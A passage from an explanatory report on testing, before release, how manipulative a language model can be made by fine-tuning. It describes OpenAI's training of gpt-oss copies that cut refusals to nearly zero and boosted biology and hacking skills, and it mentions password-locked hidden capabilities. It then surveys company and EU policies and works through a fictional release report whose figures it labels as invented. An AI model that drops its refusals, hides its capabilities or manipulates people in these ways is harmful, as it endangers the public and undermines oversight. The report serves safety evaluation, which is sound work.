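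That consultancy could already reach 8 points with the weaker model, so releasing the new one would add 3. A student with 100 conversations could reach only 2.5 points with the weaker model and 8 with the new one, a difference of 5.5. The release would help the student more, because 100 conversations are too few to teach the weaker model an ability it lacks.

Real curves would be much less tidy. The table has 14 separate measurements, since the first two columns share a starting point. With 1,650 volunteers for each, as in the larger comparisons by Hackenburg and colleagues, an evaluator would need 23,100 people, and differences of half a point would still be too small to detect. The evaluator could instead trace the general shape of the curves on simulated listeners and use volunteers only for the untrained model, the 100-conversation copy and the final copy. A second training run for each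 of those two copies would help check that the first result was not due to chance.

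## Turning the result into a release decision

Even with an estimate of how manipulative a model could become, the developer has to decide how much is too much, which other models to compare it with, and how far the estimate might be too low before deciding whether to release it. No developer appears to have published a release decision based on training a model to manipulate. The best-documented case of this kind of reasoning concerns biology and hacking.

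### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained copies to be as dangerous as they could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they assume an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

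The researchers used two kinds of training. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. The second aimed to make it better at biology or hacking. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions.

Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests, mostly because the trained copy of the model had stopped refusing and could browse the web. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the trained copy outscored the human experts. The copy stayed below expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it for that task.

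Training for hacking barely improved performance. The fine-tuned copy did slightly better on the hardest puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and without hints it never succeeded in simulated computer networks. The original model had not refused any of these tests, so there were no refusals for training to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and stopping too soon. Imitating a stronger model's solutions and choosing among several attempts added no more than four percentage points.

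Fine-tuning might sharply raise the persuasion scores of a model that refuses to pressure anyone, as it did gpt-oss's scores in biology, but hardly change those of a model that already argues as well as it can.

OpenAI compared the trained copies with o3, one of its commercial models, which it had judged to be below its "High" level, at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests, the biology copy beat o3 on one test, by a single point, and lost on the rest. The hacking copy did not beat o3 on any test. In biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the trained model was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

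The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology, but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The researchers also gave reasons why they might have underestimated the danger. Their training dataset was small and left out many relevant skills, and they gave the model only basic tools. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data, and an attacker might gain something by putting it back. They looked for signs of this by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model whose training data had included more biology. The two did about equally well, which suggests that restoring the filtered material would bring no quick gain.

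A comparison with the current frontier can quickly go out of date, as the hacking result shows. In 2025, the researchers put every model they had evaluated well below the High level for cybersecurity. A year later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the level above High, in its forthcoming model Astra. Astra was a different and much newer model, so the announcement doesn't show that the gpt-oss result was wrong.

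Later examples are hard to find. Tse and colleagues, who want such tests before every open-weight release, cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of caution. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The timing resembles OpenAI's, but Tse and colleagues don't mention Z.AI training a copy of the model to do harm.

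### Comparing a trained model with untrained rivals

OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with the other open-weight models.

This error has a predictable direction. Let F be the trained model's score, R the rival's score as published, and R* the rival's score after equally good training. The fair difference is F − R*, but the researchers measured F − R. Since an attacker can always leave the rival as it is, R* is at least as large as R, and

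F − R ≥ F − R*.

So the comparison exaggerates how much the new model adds. A small gap is reassuring, but a large one may only mean that the developer trained one model and not the other. A small gap is less reassuring if the developer trained its own model badly, because an attacker might then get more than F from it.

The AISI persuasion experiments show how large this error can be. When a reward model chose the replies, the large Llama model had a persuasive effect of 9.76 points and the small one 8.97, a gap of 0.79. Without the reward model, the small model's effect was 5.93 points. Using the reward model on only the large model would therefore have given a gap of 3.83 points, almost five times the gap when both use it.

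A developer testing for manipulation should therefore train at least the strongest public rival in the same way, and test both on the same issues with people recruited at the same time. That roughly doubles the cost of training. A cheaper option is to train only the new model first and stop if the gap between the two models is already small.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is how much harm people could do with a model, and marginal risk is how much more they could do than with the models and tools they already have. OpenAI's comparison with o3 mainly helps estimate absolute risk, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below a fixed level of danger. Its comparison with other open-weight models helps estimate marginal risk.

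Withholding a model achieves little if an equally manipulative one is already public, but each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the most persuasive public model can be trained to score 10 points, and a rule forbids developers from releasing a model that can be trained to score more than 1 point higher than the best public one. After five releases, attackers could reach 15 points without any developer breaking the rule. The gpt-oss researchers warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as added risk.

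A rule based only on marginal risk also lets the least careful developer set the standard. Once one company has released a dangerous model, its competitors can all cite it to justify releasing equally dangerous ones. An absolute limit avoids this, but it can stop a careful company from releasing a model that would make no practical difference to the overall risk.

Test scores can also miss part of the marginal risk. The gpt-oss paper mentions that models may differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run. If a new model were no more persuasive than other models but cost a tenth as much to run, a campaign could hold ten times as many conversations for the same money.

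### What Google and OpenAI do about manipulation

Google announced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and it remains in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for "substantially".

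Google uses both kinds of comparison. It defines the additional harm relative to a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if its competitors are just as manipulative. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them.

Google promises to run the tests with suitable supporting software, computing power and "other augmentations", but it doesn't mention fine-tuning. The manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's official documentation come from the prompting experiments that Akbulut and colleagues describe, so they are weak evidence of what someone who stole the weights could achieve.

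OpenAI, by contrast, has dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Its first framework, from 2023, had four levels of persuasion risk, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

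OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion probably affected what it tested in gpt-oss four months later. The researchers chose biology and cybersecurity from the three categories the company still tracked. Under the 2023 framework, persuasion would have been a candidate too.

Persuasion reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. It lists harmful manipulation among four serious risks but sets levels only for the other three. OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, especially against influence operations.

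There is a good argument for monitoring. A test on paid volunteers can't measure how many people a propaganda campaign would reach, but a company that hosts its model can look for coordinated accounts and close them. It can't do this for an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, so these models need the test before release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger TheZvi accepts that society must provide much of the response to persuasion, but argues that OpenAI should still track it.

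### What the European rules require

The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules require companies with the most advanced models to address risks including harmful manipulation. The European Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

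The same law also bans some manipulative AI systems outright. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when the manipulation causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Training a copy for a supervised experiment differs from selling a manipulative product, but a company would still want legal advice before testing the copy on people.

Companies can follow the Commission's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It can involve persuasion as well as deception, so a rise in persuasive effect is relevant even without proof that the model bypassed people's reasoning.

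Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. For these four, signatories must define measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. The code lets signatories use different criteria for other risks if levels are unsuitable, but not for manipulation. OpenAI's published framework is hard to reconcile with the requirement to define levels, but it is only a public summary. The full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain them.

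The code doesn't require fine-tuning in every test. But signatories must match what likely misusers could do, so testing an open-weight model by prompting alone would be hard to defend. For a hosted model, the need for fine-tuning depends on whether customers can train it and how seriously the company takes the possibility of theft.

| Policy | Threshold for manipulation | Fine-tuning in the test |
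|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Exploratory, with no figure | Not named |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | None | Persuasion not tracked |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Risk listed, but no levels | Prefers monitoring after release |
| EU code of practice | Signatories must set measurable levels | Needed if likely misusers can do it |
| Tse and colleagues (a proposal) | Red line for large-scale manipulation | Needed before an open release |

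Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, although the office may allow a short delay. In the report, the company explains why the risk is acceptable, how large a safety margin it used, and what foreseeable changes would undermine its conclusion. METR's *Safety Security Framework diff* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes manipulation among its four main risks.

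### A worked report for a fictional model

Suppose a company has built a model called Larch and wants to offer it through its own website, where customers can't fine-tune it. The company might also publish the weights. All the figures in this report are invented. Effects are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Limit, set before testing | No release if the cautious estimate exceeds 15 points |
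| Audience | 11,550 UK adults recruited online, in seven groups of 1,650 |
| Subjects | 60 policy issues that did not appear in the training data |
| Default effect | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.4) |
| Instructed effect, helpful-only version | 9.1 (8.1 to 10.1) |
| Trained effect | 12.3 (11.3 to 13.3) |
| Trained effect after a month | 4.8 (3.6 to 6.0) |
| Strongest public rival, same training | 11.8 (10.8 to 12.8) |
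| Replies with a manipulative cue | Default 1%, instructed 11%, trained 24% |
| Training budget | $300,000 of computing and 20,000 recorded conversations |
| Actors covered | People who can only prompt, and teams with no more money, data or skill than the testers |
| Actors not covered | Governments and large companies with bigger budgets or better data |
| Safety margin | 1.5 points for the website, 1.9 for published weights |
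| Cautious estimate | 11.6 points for the website, 15.2 for published weights |
| Decision | Offer Larch on the website, but do not publish the weights |
| Next test | By 1 June 2027, or before releasing any version with further training |

Website customers can only prompt the model, so the company's estimate for them starts from the top of the instructed interval, 10.1 points, and adds 1.5 for better prompts and for choosing among several replies. Anyone could retrain published weights, so the estimate for publishing them starts from the top of the trained interval, 13.3 points.

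The margin for published weights has two parts. The first allows for incomplete training. In an earlier password-locked test, the company's method had recovered only 80% of a known hidden effect. Training raised Larch's effect by 3.2 points, from 9.1 to 12.3. If that was also only 80% of the possible gain, the full gain would be 3.2/0.8 = 4.0 points, so the company adds 0.8. (The earlier test used simulated listeners, which makes the 80% a rough guide at best.)

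The second part accounts for future improvements in training methods. The company trained copies with $3,000, $30,000 and $300,000 of computing, and they reached 9.9, 11.1 and 12.3 points, so each tenfold increase added 1.2 points. If methods become three times as efficient each year, $300,000 will buy nine times as much training after two years, which adds 1.2 × log₁₀ 9, or about 1.1 points. The company looks two years ahead for published weights because it can't recall them, while for the website it only has to look ahead to the next test.

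The total of 15.2 is just over the limit, and with groups of this size, the true gain from a tenfold increase in spending could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7 points. At 0.7, the estimate would be 14.8 and the company could publish. The company should therefore set the formula for the margin before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to choose the assumption that permits the release.

On marginal risk alone, publishing the weights looks reasonable. Larch beats its trained rival by 0.5 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.5, so there may be no difference. The company withholds the weights because it had committed to an absolute limit. Its competitors might call this pointless, but the alternative would be to judge each release only against what has already been released.

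The 15-point limit is a judgement about how much influence is tolerable, which no experiment can determine. It is slightly below the 15.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for the most persuasive systems in their study, but different issues and participants could easily shift that estimate by more than the 0.9-point gap. The limit therefore makes sense only for tests run in the same way.

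The cue rates rise along with the persuasive effect. This suggests that the trained copy relies more on manipulation, but it doesn't show how much of the copy's influence comes from manipulation. A reader would also want to know how many of the copy's claims were false.

The European Commission's code determines when the next test is due. A company must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if nothing relevant has changed, if it is about to release a stronger model, or if the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe. If the company plans a change that could undermine the safety case, such as further training, it must complete a new assessment before customers get the new version. Serious incidents and better test methods can also require an earlier update.

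The testing schedule may be tight. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The one-month follow-up in this example would use all of that time, leaving none to train a model or recruit participants.

### Consent and debriefing

Testing a manipulative model on people creates duties towards them. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised Google's study. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to complete a quiz to check their understanding.

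Consent is difficult because participants who know that a chatbot is about to manipulate them towards a particular view will be on guard, which would change the result. Researchers can instead tell them in advance that they may talk with an AI that tries to influence them and may give false information, without revealing the AI's goal. Afterwards, researchers can explain the rest and then let participants withdraw their data.

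A general debriefing may not be enough after a conversation with a trained copy. If the model made 20 claims and six were false, the participant needs to know which six. Researchers could check each transcript and send corrections, though this would be expensive with thousands of participants. They should also ask for participants' opinions again after the debriefing. In the AISI experiments, more than a third of the change in opinion remained a month later, so researchers can't assume that the effects will wear off.

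People in the control group may need debriefing too. In Google's study, they read cards that deliberately favoured one side. This problem largely disappears if the control group chats about an unrelated topic instead, as most of AISI's did.

### Keeping the trained copy secure

The trained copy is more dangerous than the original model because it has already been trained to stop refusing and to manipulate more effectively. OpenAI did not release the weights of its trained gpt-oss copies, and it described its methods only in general terms to avoid helping attackers.

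The EU code says signatories should keep a register of every device that holds a copy of unreleased weights, restrict access, set up alerts for copying to unapproved devices, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. When a model reaches Google's manipulation threshold, Google recommends protecting its weights from insiders and well-funded criminal groups, with measures that can include background checks and simulated attacks. It doesn't recommend the strictest protection, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself in other ways.

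The code exempts a model from these security duties if a publicly available model is more capable. That exemption is a poor fit for a trained copy, which needs to be secured because of its ability to manipulate people. The copy may be better at manipulation than any public model, even if some public models are better at programming and mathematics.

Other files need the same protection. If researchers train only a small set of added weights, the resulting file is much easier to steal than the whole model, and anyone who has the original model can combine the two. A reward model may be even more useful to a thief because it can choose replies for other models, as in the AISI experiments with Llama models. Transcripts of successful conversations can serve as demonstrations and also contain participants' personal opinions.

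Deleting the copy after the test is the safest course, but it prevents outsiders from checking the result. Under the code, companies must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and the AI Office can ask to see it, but they don't have to keep the trained copy that long. A company could store the copy securely until independent evaluators have repeated the main measurements, then delete it and keep the training settings and results. If a regulator later doubted the figures, the company could use those settings to train a new copy.
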